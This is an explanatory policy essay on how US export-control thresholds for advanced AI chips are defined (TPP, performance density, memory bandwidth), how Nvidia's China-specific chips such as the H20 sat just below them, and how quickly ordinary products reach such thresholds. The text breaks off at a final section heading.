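# Setting export control thresholds for advanced AI chips so that they last

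## What a chip threshold is and why it goes out of date

An export control is a legal limit on what companies may sell or send to buyers abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, and change the rules without first publishing a proposal for comment.

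Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted the sale to China of chips used to train and run large AI models. The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance as reasons. BIS decided which chips the rule covers by setting a threshold, a technical value above which an exporter needs a licence, or above which BIS will refuse one.

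A chip threshold sits in an entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Entry 3A090 covers chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain those chips, because otherwise a buyer could import the same chips inside a server. One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian computers that contain a single 3A090 chip. BIS (2023) declined, reasoning that people could then avoid the chip control by assembling the chips into computers.

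A numerical threshold also suits an agency as small as BIS. It has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report by the think tank CSIS. Exporters therefore mostly decide for themselves whether a chip is controlled, so they need a test that an engineer can apply using the chip's data sheet.

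### Needing a licence, and getting one

When a chip is listed, exporters must apply for a licence to ship it to certain destinations, but the listing itself does not ban the export. BIS decides each application under a separate provision, the licence review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Under a presumption of approval, it normally grants the licence. Newspapers use "chip ban" to mean a licence requirement combined with a presumption of denial.

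CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered how BIS would treat exports of Nvidia's H100 chip under the October 2023 rule. BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship it to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, grant one for the Saudi subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud, and judge an application for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, on its merits. The chip is the same in all three cases, so a government can tighten or loosen a control a great deal without changing the performance threshold in the list entry.

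American rules can also apply to chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment and the product and its destination meet set criteria. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this kind of rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from manufacturing chips designed by China's Huawei. In December 2024 BIS applied it to memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean firms that use American manufacturing equipment. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), BIS guidance from May 2025 treats Chinese-designed chips that meet the 3A090 description as likely subject to US rules wherever they are made. These include Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

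A threshold only works if someone who has to obey it handles the chip. CSIS observes that Washington does not expect Chinese firms inside China to comply. The pressure falls on companies in the United States and allied countries, which face legal and financial risk if they break the rules. When a Chinese firm designs a chip and a Chinese factory makes it, BIS may call the chip illegal and still be unable to keep it from a Chinese buyer.

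### Total processing performance

The American measure of a chip's computing power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the bit length puts work at different lengths on one scale. For example, according to the official technical note reprinted in GOMSA (2026), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The exporter must use the maximum theoretical speed and may not add gains from skipping zeros in the data.

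The H100 was the frontier chip (the most capable AI chip on sale at a given date) around the time the controls began. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, a little over three times the 4,800 threshold. This is close to a figure from a later rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

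A threshold needs a measure that any two engineers will compute the same way, and BIS took two attempts to define one. Its 2022 text used "bits × TOPS" (TOPS is trillions of operations per second), but exporters complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations". BIS accepted this and wrote the present formula a year later.

### The American lines since 2022

- October 2022: BIS required a licence for China for chips that scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a condition that ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records.
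- October 2023: BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, kept 4,800, and added chips from 1,600 upwards if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more, with lighter treatment for a band below.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in leading AI chips, through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
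- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement with quantity limits for most countries, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.
- January 2026: BIS moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
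- November 2026: BIS required a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, a figure that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

That is six rules in a little over four years. Some of the changes came from politics, and some from designers building chips to fit just under the threshold. The rest came from chip performance rising while the thresholds stayed fixed.

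### Ordinary products climb up to the line

Within a few years, products that nobody meant to restrict match the performance of an earlier year's best chip. By October 2023 this had happened with the 4,800 threshold. CSET lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game card, among the chips that exporters could send to China only after notifying BIS 25 days ahead. That category includes chips for uses outside the data centre once they reach 4,800.

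BIS anticipated this problem. In the same rule, it exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so that the controls would "not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). But the exemption stops at a TPP of 4,800. That limit is also fixed, so each generation of gaming cards will bring more models up to it.

The harm here is mostly that exporters file paperwork for sales that pose little danger, and licensing officers at a small agency spend time reading it that they could spend on other work.

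A chip threshold can still serve its purpose when the most advanced chips far exceed it. For years the United States followed what National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals and raising the limits as technology advanced. In 2022 he said that this approach no longer fitted the times and that the aim was now "as large a lead as possible". Given that aim, a fixed threshold works as intended while the frontier advances, because the gap between the chips American and Chinese firms can buy grows every year. The threshold goes out of date when harmless products also exceed it, or when the restricted buyer no longer needs imports.

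### Foreign designers climb up to the line

Once the restricted country's own designers can make a chip as good as the ones BIS refuses to license, refusing a license blocks the sale but does not deny the buyer that level of performance. Export control lawyers call this foreign availability, meaning that the buyer can get a comparable product in comparable quantity from a source that the country imposing the controls cannot restrict.

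In a 2023 reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had aimed its chip controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese firms need and Chinese industry does not make. The commenter had warned that the rules were already giving China's own materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gap, promised to adjust its controls as warranted, and asked the public for information on what Chinese industry could do. BIS probably had less of this information than it wanted.

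The number of chips China can make matters as much as their quality. A Chinese chip that matches an American one on the data sheet does little for Chinese AI companies if factories can make only a few of them. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's inability to produce advanced chips at scale its central bottleneck in AI.

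### Different repairs

Raising the threshold is not the right response to both problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that the threshold is 4,800, new gaming cards reach 6,000, and the best chip that Chinese factories make in volume reaches 3,000. Raising the threshold to 6,500 would allow exports of the gaming cards, but also of data-centre chips more than twice as powerful as anything Chinese buyers could get at home. Exempting gaming cards by type, with a moving performance ceiling, would weaken the controls much less.

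If gaming cards instead reach 4,000 and Chinese factories mass-produce chips rated 6,000, exempting gaming cards changes nothing. Refusing to sell a chip rated 5,000 sends the order to a Chinese rival and slows nobody down. BIS can either raise the threshold to near the Chinese chip's level or control an input that the Chinese maker still has to import. The December 2024 rule took the second approach with high-bandwidth memory. Huawei was designing its own AI chips but still bought this memory from foreign suppliers, chiefly Samsung, according to CSIS.

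Before changing a threshold, an official needs to know whether the chips it covers have become ordinary or whether the buyer can now replace them. Product catalogues and price lists show which chips have become ordinary. Judging what the buyer can replace requires knowing how many chips Chinese factories produce and how many of those work.

### Raising the line too fast

A government can also raise a threshold too far. Announcing the January 2026 change, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Few people dispute that, but there is disagreement about how far the threshold should move and on what evidence. Khawam notes that even with the new rule's cap on shipments, China could acquire nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, about twice what its own factories were likely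 to produce that year. If that estimate is roughly right, the change raised the threshold well past what Chinese industry could supply itself.

BIS can quickly raise a threshold that is too low or lower one that is too high, but lowering it doesn't bring back the chips exported in the meantime, which keep working. When the October 2023 rule came out, CSET expected Chinese companies to rely for a while on stockpiles they had imported earlier. This is a good reason to raise thresholds carefully, but keeping them too low may also have lasting effects. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, argued that strict controls had let Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, take market share from American firms. Customers who have rebuilt their systems around a rival's chips may not come back.

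BIS has accepted that its numbers "over time may need to be reevaluated", but it has not committed to a date or a method. A method would start with what to measure, since TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips. Regulators would then forecast how soon ordinary products will reach the controlled performance, and what chips foreign designers will be able to make and in what quantity. The second forecast has to include the effect of the threshold itself, which may spur those designers on. Regulators can judge whether a workable threshold exists, and choose a reference point for today's AI chips, only after making both forecasts. The American government faced the same question of workability over computers in the 1990s. The last step is to decide how the threshold will change and whether to add a limit on total computing power.

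## Choosing what to measure

AI companies use chips for training, which means running enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Both depend on how fast a chip calculates, how much its memory holds, how fast that memory delivers data, and how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. If a regulator limits only some of these, a manufacturer can reduce the limited ones and keep or improve the rest. Nvidia did this after both the 2022 and the 2023 American rules.

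### Computing power

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's arithmetic speed. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security defined one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, as manufacturers do on their data sheets. The resulting figure is an upper limit, the speed at which a chip could train a model if it never had to wait for data.

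CSIS explains that a powerful processor with slow memory often sits idle while it waits for data. Two chips can have the same total processing performance (TPP) even if one runs continuously and the other is idle most of the time.

TPP also doesn't account for how engineers use the arithmetic. The formula multiplies operations per second by bit length, so a chip scores the same for many operations on short numbers as for fewer operations on long ones. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip before the H100, performs 156 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both speeds give a TPP of 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold, but an engineer whose model works with 8-bit numbers gets four times as many operations as one who needs 32 bits. Developers have moved towards shorter numbers over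 the years, so a fixed TPP threshold allows more useful work than it used to.

A manufacturer can stay under a TPP threshold by selling a larger number of weaker chips. That only helps the buyer if the chips work well together, so in 2022 BIS also measured the speed of the links between chips.

### Links between chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split the training across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Interconnect bandwidth limits how well they work together as a single machine.

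The October 2022 rule set its interconnect threshold at 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic to memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security included chips that were "programmable" to reach that rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by shipping a fast chip with a removable software limit. That was a sensible precaution. Nvidia uses its driver software to block direct communication between its gaming cards, but Gupta and colleagues report that the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers in June 2024 that restored it on the RTX 4090.

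BIS required a licence only when a chip met both the link-speed condition and the TPP threshold. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the requirement by falling below either one, and could choose whichever mattered less to its customers. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it introduced the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but almost all of its computing power for AI. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence even though its TPP was about three times the threshold.

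Slower links are only a small disadvantage for buyers. According to Tom's Hardware, it was clear by late 2023 that Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems, and that the chip was years ahead of anything Chinese designers offered. When BIS revised the rule, it similarly wrote that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

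Nvidia did not publish unit sales for either chip. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. These orders came from only four buyers, and the new rule took effect in November 2023, before the 2024 deliveries were due.

### Performance density

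In October 2023, BIS replaced the interconnect test with a performance density test, which counts only part of a chip's area. A chip package can hold several pieces of silicon, called dies. BIS counts the processing dies that have three-dimensional transistors, which CSET says typically means the 16-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer, and excludes separate memory stacks. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's score by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

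Density is meant to stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6.25. If the manufacturer cuts the design in half, each half has a TPP of 2,500, well under the 4,800 threshold, but its area also halves, so its density is still 6.25. BIS also adds up the TPP of chips on the same circuit board, so mounting the two halves side by side would not avoid the threshold either.

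Density also let BIS control weaker chips without catching too many old ones. CSET reasons that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that this alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. Old chips need more silicon to reach the same TPP, so their density is lower. Newer, denser chips usually use less energy and make training cheaper.

The rule puts data-centre chips into these bands:

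| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China | What the band is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused | The most powerful chips |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused | Smaller advanced chips that a buyer could combine |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead | Mid-range chips that a well-funded buyer could train on |
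| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead | Smaller, fairly dense chips that a well-funded buyer could train on |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more always falls in the top row, whatever its density.

Dropping the interconnect condition would have been enough to capture the A800 and H800, since both had a TPP above 4,800; the density threshold mattered for the chips Nvidia designed next. Officials nonetheless gave density much of the credit for closing the gap, and Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that they expected the density threshold to capture both chips.

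The table leaves three kinds of data-centre chip uncontrolled: those with a TPP under 1,600, those under 2,400 with a density below 3.2, and those under 4,800 with a density below 1.6. It sets no limits on memory or links. A designer who wants the best legal chip should therefore stay just below the limits for one of these three kinds and fit the fastest memory and links available.

### The H20, test by test

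Nvidia did almost exactly that. By the time the research firm SemiAnalysis described three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, Nvidia already had samples and planned mass production within a month. The most important, the H20, used the same silicon design as the H100 with part of it switched off.

Here is how the H20 fares under the 2023 rule.

1. **Purpose.** Nvidia built it for data-centre servers, so the exemption for chips not meant for data centres does not apply.
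2. **TPP.** Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* gives 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both come to a TPP of 2,368.
3. **Density.** Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives 2.9, which implies an area of about 817 square millimetres.
4. **Is the TPP 4,800 or more?** No.
5. **Is the TPP at least 1,600, with a density of at least 5.92?** The TPP is high enough, but the density is about half the required figure.
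6. **Is the TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, with a density between 1.6 and 5.92?** The density is in range, but the TPP is 32 points too low.
7. **Is the TPP at least 1,600, with a density between 3.2 and 5.92?** The TPP is high enough, but the density is 0.3 too low.

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence and without notifying BIS. If the chip had been 1.4 per cent faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before each new sale.

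The large die helped keep the density low. All of its area counts, including the parts that Nvidia disabled, so every reduction in computing power also reduced the density. The H100, which uses the same die, has a density of around 19.

In the H20, Nvidia kept or improved almost everything that BIS did not measure. According to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,600 for the H100. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the A800's, which Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule. Nvidia had no reason to slow the H20's links because BIS had stopped measuring link speed.

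A chip can lose most of its TPP but far less of its speed on some tasks. By TPP, the H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports a synthetic test in which it was only 28 per cent slower than the top H100. That single test is weak evidence about training large models, where the loss of computing power matters most.

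The H20 did best at inference. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the three China chips, very probably the H20, would run large language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. This is because the chip has to read through the model's weights to produce each new word or piece of a word. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second at 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the H100 can read them about 51 times at 3,600. Most of the H100's extra computing power goes unused in this task.

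Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. Wccftech reports that Nvidia began taking orders in February 2024 at around $12,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites analyst Claus Aasholm's estimate that sales were growing 50 per cent a quarter. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported a forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China in the following months. If that forecast was roughly right, Nvidia sold far more H20s before the government intervened than the 100,000 A800s that the four Chinese companies had ordered for 2023.

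### Memory bandwidth

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled memory as a separate component in its December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It used a new measure, memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a memory stack or package in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. The licence requirement applies above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold.

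BIS said it divided bandwidth by area because a chip designer could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Performance density is based on the same reasoning, applied to small processors.

Stacks below a second threshold, 3.3, can qualify for an exception to the licence requirement if American or allied companies handle the sale and packaging under strict conditions. A hypothetical stack that delivers 250 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimetres would score 2.5, so it would need a licence unless the seller met those conditions. CSIS therefore treats 3.3 as the effective threshold. It says that HBM2, a type of memory from 2016, falls below 3.3 and everything newer falls above it.

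The control does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, if the package is mainly for processing. BIS reasoned that its thresholds for finished chips dealt with those products, but those thresholds did not measure memory. So in early 2025 a Chinese company that could not import HBM3 to put on a Huawei chip could still import 96 gigabytes of it mounted on an H20.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing and added that the requirement covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The 2023 bands had left out both measures. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

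The licence requirement for the H20 remained, but in July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. Because the government changed course so quickly, the episode provides little evidence about how well a memory limit would work.

Later decisions made the gap in the measures more important. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H20 was the best American AI chip that China could buy until President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. IFP, a think tank, points out that the H200 and the H100 contain the same processor die. The H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of newer HBM, while the H100 has five older ones. A regulator who looks only at TPP and density cannot tell these two chips apart. BIS added a memory bandwidth figure for finished chips in January 2026.

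A limit on memory bandwidth also has a loophole, because a manufacturer can fit slower memory and the buyer can then spread a model over two chips. Each chip reads half of the weights, so together they can work about as fast as one chip with twice the bandwidth, provided that the links between them are fast. The limit is therefore stronger if the regulator limits interconnect too, and the April 2025 requirement covered both.

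### Memory capacity

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip. If it doesn't, engineers have to split it across several chips, which lose time exchanging data. Gupta and colleagues argue that a chip with a lot of memory can be more useful than one with many fast cores, and that university laboratories with tight budgets often choose chips by memory per dollar. The H20, sold in the Chinese market, is better than the common version of the H100 on this measure, with 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80.

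Even so, memory capacity makes a poor threshold. Software can do much of the work of splitting a model among chips. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model with Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, which divides a model's weights and working data among many chips and can also use the server's ordinary memory. A capacity limit would also catch a lot of harmless equipment, since manufacturers can put large amounts of slow, cheap memory on a workstation card.

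### Does better software make hardware limits pointless?

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues argue that no hardware threshold will hold, whatever BIS measures, because better software keeps making weaker chips more useful. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model Tencent released in November 2024 that matched or beat leading open models of the time on several tests. According to its documentation, Tencent trained the model on H20s.

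Several techniques helped Tencent train Hunyuan-Large. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks but runs only some of them on each input, so a company can train a larger model with the same amount of computing. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers for much of the training. Gupta and colleagues cite results in which such mixed-precision training ran up to 2.5 times faster than 32-bit training on chips like the A100. They conclude that Washington should stop relying on broad chip controls and instead identify the harmful uses of AI that it cares about, then train models for those tasks on restricted hardware to learn what Chinese laboratories could achieve.

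The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent's code required modern Nvidia data-centre chips, but they could not tell from the code which ones. They relied on Tencent's own statement to identify the chips as H20s, and a Chinese company has an obvious reason to name the legal chip. The paper also does not report the number of chips or the training time, so readers cannot tell how much more Tencent spent than it would have with H100s. Its claim that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance comes from the Wccftech report of a single synthetic test.

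Most of these techniques are public, and American companies developed several of them, so a laboratory with ten times as many chips can use the same software and still have ten times as much computing power. Software gains do make a fixed threshold less restrictive each year, because a company can train a better model with the same TPP, but they don't remove the advantage of having more or better chips. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent had used A100s and H100s for other models, which suggests that it still wanted the restricted chips when it could get them.

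The H20 is an odd example for the general claim because it had better memory than the H100 and much faster links than the A800. The criticism of American policy that follows most directly from Hunyuan-Large is that BIS had left out two important measures, memory and link speed.

### When to add another measure

If a manufacturer sells a chip just below a threshold, the regulator should check whether the threshold is based on the wrong measure. Any threshold will have products just below it, so the regulator should look at how well the chip does the job that the government wanted to prevent. The A800 and H800 trained models nearly as well as the chips they replaced, so the 2022 interconnect test failed. The H20 is a mixed case because it was much weaker at training, which BIS wrote the 2023 bands to control, but excellent at inference, which the bands did not address.

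A regulator can look for this kind of problem before publishing a rule by asking a few chip engineers to design the best product the draft would allow. For the 2023 bands, they would probably have designed something close to the H20: a TPP just under 2,400, a density just under 3.2, and the fastest memory on the market. If the regulator would not want that chip exported, the draft needs another measure.

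How the regulator combines measures matters as much as which ones it picks. If the control applies only to chips that exceed two limits, a manufacturer can avoid it by reducing whichever number is easier to reduce. If exceeding either limit is enough, the manufacturer has to reduce both numbers, but the control also covers more ordinary products. A separate limit on memory bandwidth would have covered the H20, for example, but a low enough limit would also cover graphics cards that nobody is worried about.

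Each added measure also makes the rule harder to follow. After the 2022 rule, one commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that some firms would refuse legal sales as a result. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. The 2023 version was still confusing. BIS wrote, in reply to a question, that it had kept the interconnect bandwidth parameter, but the new entry for chips contains no interconnect test.

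Some measures are also hard for outsiders to check. CSET could not find the die area for some chips it examined, so it could not calculate their density. Chip factories have no technology to calculate TPP or density from a customer's design files. BIS instead requires them to investigate further if a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and use HBM. Factory engineers can check both facts, though a transistor count is only a crude guide to performance.

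Thresholds also catch ordinary products. The RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slightly weaker version, the RTX 4090D, to get under the 4,800 limit. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that people in China use 4090s for AI work, but most buyers want the card for games. Gaming cards will gain memory bandwidth and faster links over time as well as computing power, so BIS will have to keep updating every threshold it adds.

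## Estimating how fast controlled performance becomes ordinary

How often BIS has to update a threshold depends on how fast ordinary chips improve. A threshold set at four times their present computing power lasts three years if that power doubles every year and a half, and six years if it doubles every three. Officials can work this out before they publish a rule, because they need only a growth rate and the present score of an ordinary product, which they can get from the manufacturer's published specifications. The growth rate is harder to estimate, and published figures run from 23 to 138 per cent a year.

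### How fast chips improve

The most detailed estimate covers data-centre chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

performance = α × e^(β × year)

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which a standard regression can estimate. The doubling time is then 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by β. For 16-bit arithmetic, performance grew by 62 per cent a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.43 years. The performance of each year's best chip grew slightly faster, doubling every 1.32 years. Memory improved much more slowly, with capacity doubling every 3.29 years and bandwidth every 3.41 years. A threshold on memory bandwidth therefore lasts more than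 twice as long as one on computing power set at the same multiple of today's products.

Del Sozzo and colleagues used theoretical peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. That isn't a problem for export controls, since TPP is also a theoretical peak. But TPP has grown a little more slowly than their 16-bit trend. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the older chips. TPP gives a 32-bit operation twice the weight of a 16-bit one, so those chips have a higher TPP than the trend implies.

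Nvidia's newest chip, the B300, was released in 2025 and performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. It also performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which raises its TPP to 56,000. Nvidia gained more than half a doubling in TPP by speeding up 4-bit operations alone.

Other researchers find slower growth, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated 36 per cent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, a doubling time of about 2.25 years. Its studies from 2023 and 2024 covered 170 devices of many kinds and gave rarely used products the same weight as the chips that most AI companies buy. Epoch AI also tracked Tensor Cores separately, the circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply whole tables of numbers at once. Baily and colleagues, in a study of AI's effect on productivity, estimated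 23 per cent a year, a doubling time of about 3.35 years. They included mobile and desktop chips and excluded Tensor Cores.

Nvidia's own figure is far higher. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive Jensen Huang, describes a thousandfold gain between 2016 and 2024, or 138 per cent a year. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, it compares the 16-bit speed of the older chip with the 4-bit speed of the newer one. It also includes the newer chip's gain from skipping zeros, which doubles its stated speed. Under the BIS formula, TPP rose from about 300 for the older chip to about 40,000 for the newer one, a doubling time of a little over 1.1 years.

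The data-centre rate is probably too high for gaming cards and office machines. 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised the 16-bit speed of data-centre chips roughly tenfold from 2016 onwards. Nvidia's gaming cards have had both since 2018, so they can't make that gain again.

Price matters too, because few people would call a chip ordinary if it costs as much as a car. In data-centre chips, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. This estimate is less certain than the others because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for these chips, and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the chips.

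### The crossing-time calculation

The crossing time is the number of years until a class of products reaches a fixed threshold:

crossing time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ today's value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the product's performance and the threshold. A product at a quarter of the threshold is two doublings away, so with a doubling time of 1.43 years, performance reaches the threshold in about 2.9 years.

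We can test these growth rates against Nvidia's top gaming cards. The RTX 3090, released in September 2020, performs about 285 trillion 8-bit operations per second by Nvidia's specifications, a TPP of 2,280. For the top gaming card to reach 4,800, TPP had to grow 2.1-fold, or 1.07 doublings. That should have happened in spring 2022 with the 1.43-year doubling time, in early 2023 with Epoch AI's rate, and in spring 2024 with the rate from Baily and colleagues. Nvidia released the RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,285, in October 2022.

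That looks like a good result for the two faster rates, but the next generation improved slowly. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, only 27 per cent more than the 4090, which came out 27 months earlier. From the RTX 2080 Ti of 2018, with a TPP of about 1,820, to the 5090, TPP doubled roughly every 3.4 years. Gaming cards improve in jumps about two years apart, and the jumps vary in size, so the formula gives the middle of a window rather than an exact date.

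The table applies three growth rates to a budget gaming card, an entry-level workstation card and a server processor. The scores are calculated from the manufacturers' published specifications, and the times are measured from each product's release.

| Product | TPP | Threshold | Years at 1.43-year doubling | Years at 2.25 | Years at 3.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 (gaming, 2025) | 1,229 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
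| Nvidia RTX 5060 (gaming, 2025) | 1,229 | 4,800 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Nvidia RTX 2000 Ada (workstation, 2024) | 768 | 1,600 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Nvidia RTX 2000 Ada (workstation, 2024) | 768 | 4,800 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ (server, 2023) | 3,041 | 1,600 | Already above | Already above | Already above |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ (server, 2023) | 3,041 | 4,800 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

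For the two graphics cards, only the 4,800 rows matter at present, because BIS exempts chips below that score if they are not for data centres. Without the exemption, the 1,600 rows would matter too. The RTX 5060's die measures about 180 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.8, already above the 5.92 limit. A successor only 30 per cent faster would reach 1,600 and need a licence that BIS normally refuses, even though the RTX 5060 is one of the cheapest cards in Nvidia's range.

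The crossing time is proportional to the doubling time, so if the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the crossing time is also twice as long. For a product just below the threshold, that error is a matter of months, but for the workstation card the three growth rates give dates five years apart.

A mistake in the starting score adds a fixed delay, and the starting score for server processors is uncertain. Their makers rarely publish the operations per second needed to calculate TPP, so CSET multiplies the operations each core performs per cycle by the number of cores and the cycles per second. The Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At 2.9 billion cycles per second, the top speed at which all its cores run together, it performs 380 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 3,041. At its base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second,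 its TPP is 1,992. CSET used the higher speed where it could find one, and noted that BIS had not told companies which to use. For this processor, the choice shifts the crossing time by 0.9 to 2 years.

Intel then beat all three forecasts in the table. Its Xeon 6980P, released nine months after the 8592+, has twice as many cores. By the same arithmetic, its TPP is about 6,700 at the higher clock speed and about 4,200 at the base speed, so a company's choice of clock speed determines whether the chip is above the 4,800 threshold.

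### Products that have already crossed

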